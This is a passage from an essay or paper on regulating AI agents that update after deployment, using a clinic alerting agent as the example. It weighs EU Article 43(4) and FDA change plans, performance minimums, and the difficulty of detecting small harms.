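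But a plan can limit the kinds of change without listing each one. For the clinic agent, it could allow notes about a patient's language, contact times and weighing habits, as long as each note is used only for that patient. It could forbid notes that would affect the agent's decisions about when to alert a nurse. It could also require the firm to restore the assessed version if the agent sends nurses same-day alerts for fewer than 97% of deteriorating patients.

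Article 43(4) seems compatible with this approach. If its exception required an exact list of future updates, almost no learning system would qualify, because providers can't know every update in advance. The FDA might be harder to satisfy, because "notes about weighing habits" describes a planned change much more loosely than a range of weight limits does.

Limiting the kinds of note isn't enough, because Dabas and colleagues found that facts about a user can work partly as instructions. The 97% minimum would also catch harm from permitted notes, but it is hard to check. As with the refund agent, detecting a one-point change would take thousands of cases, and one clinic may see only a few dozen deteriorating patients a year. The firm would therefore have to rely on probes rather than results from real patients.

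A plan like this also depends on the agent having a definite job. If staff use a general assistant to write letters one day and sort patients the next, no single minimum covers its work, and the objection is much harder to answer.
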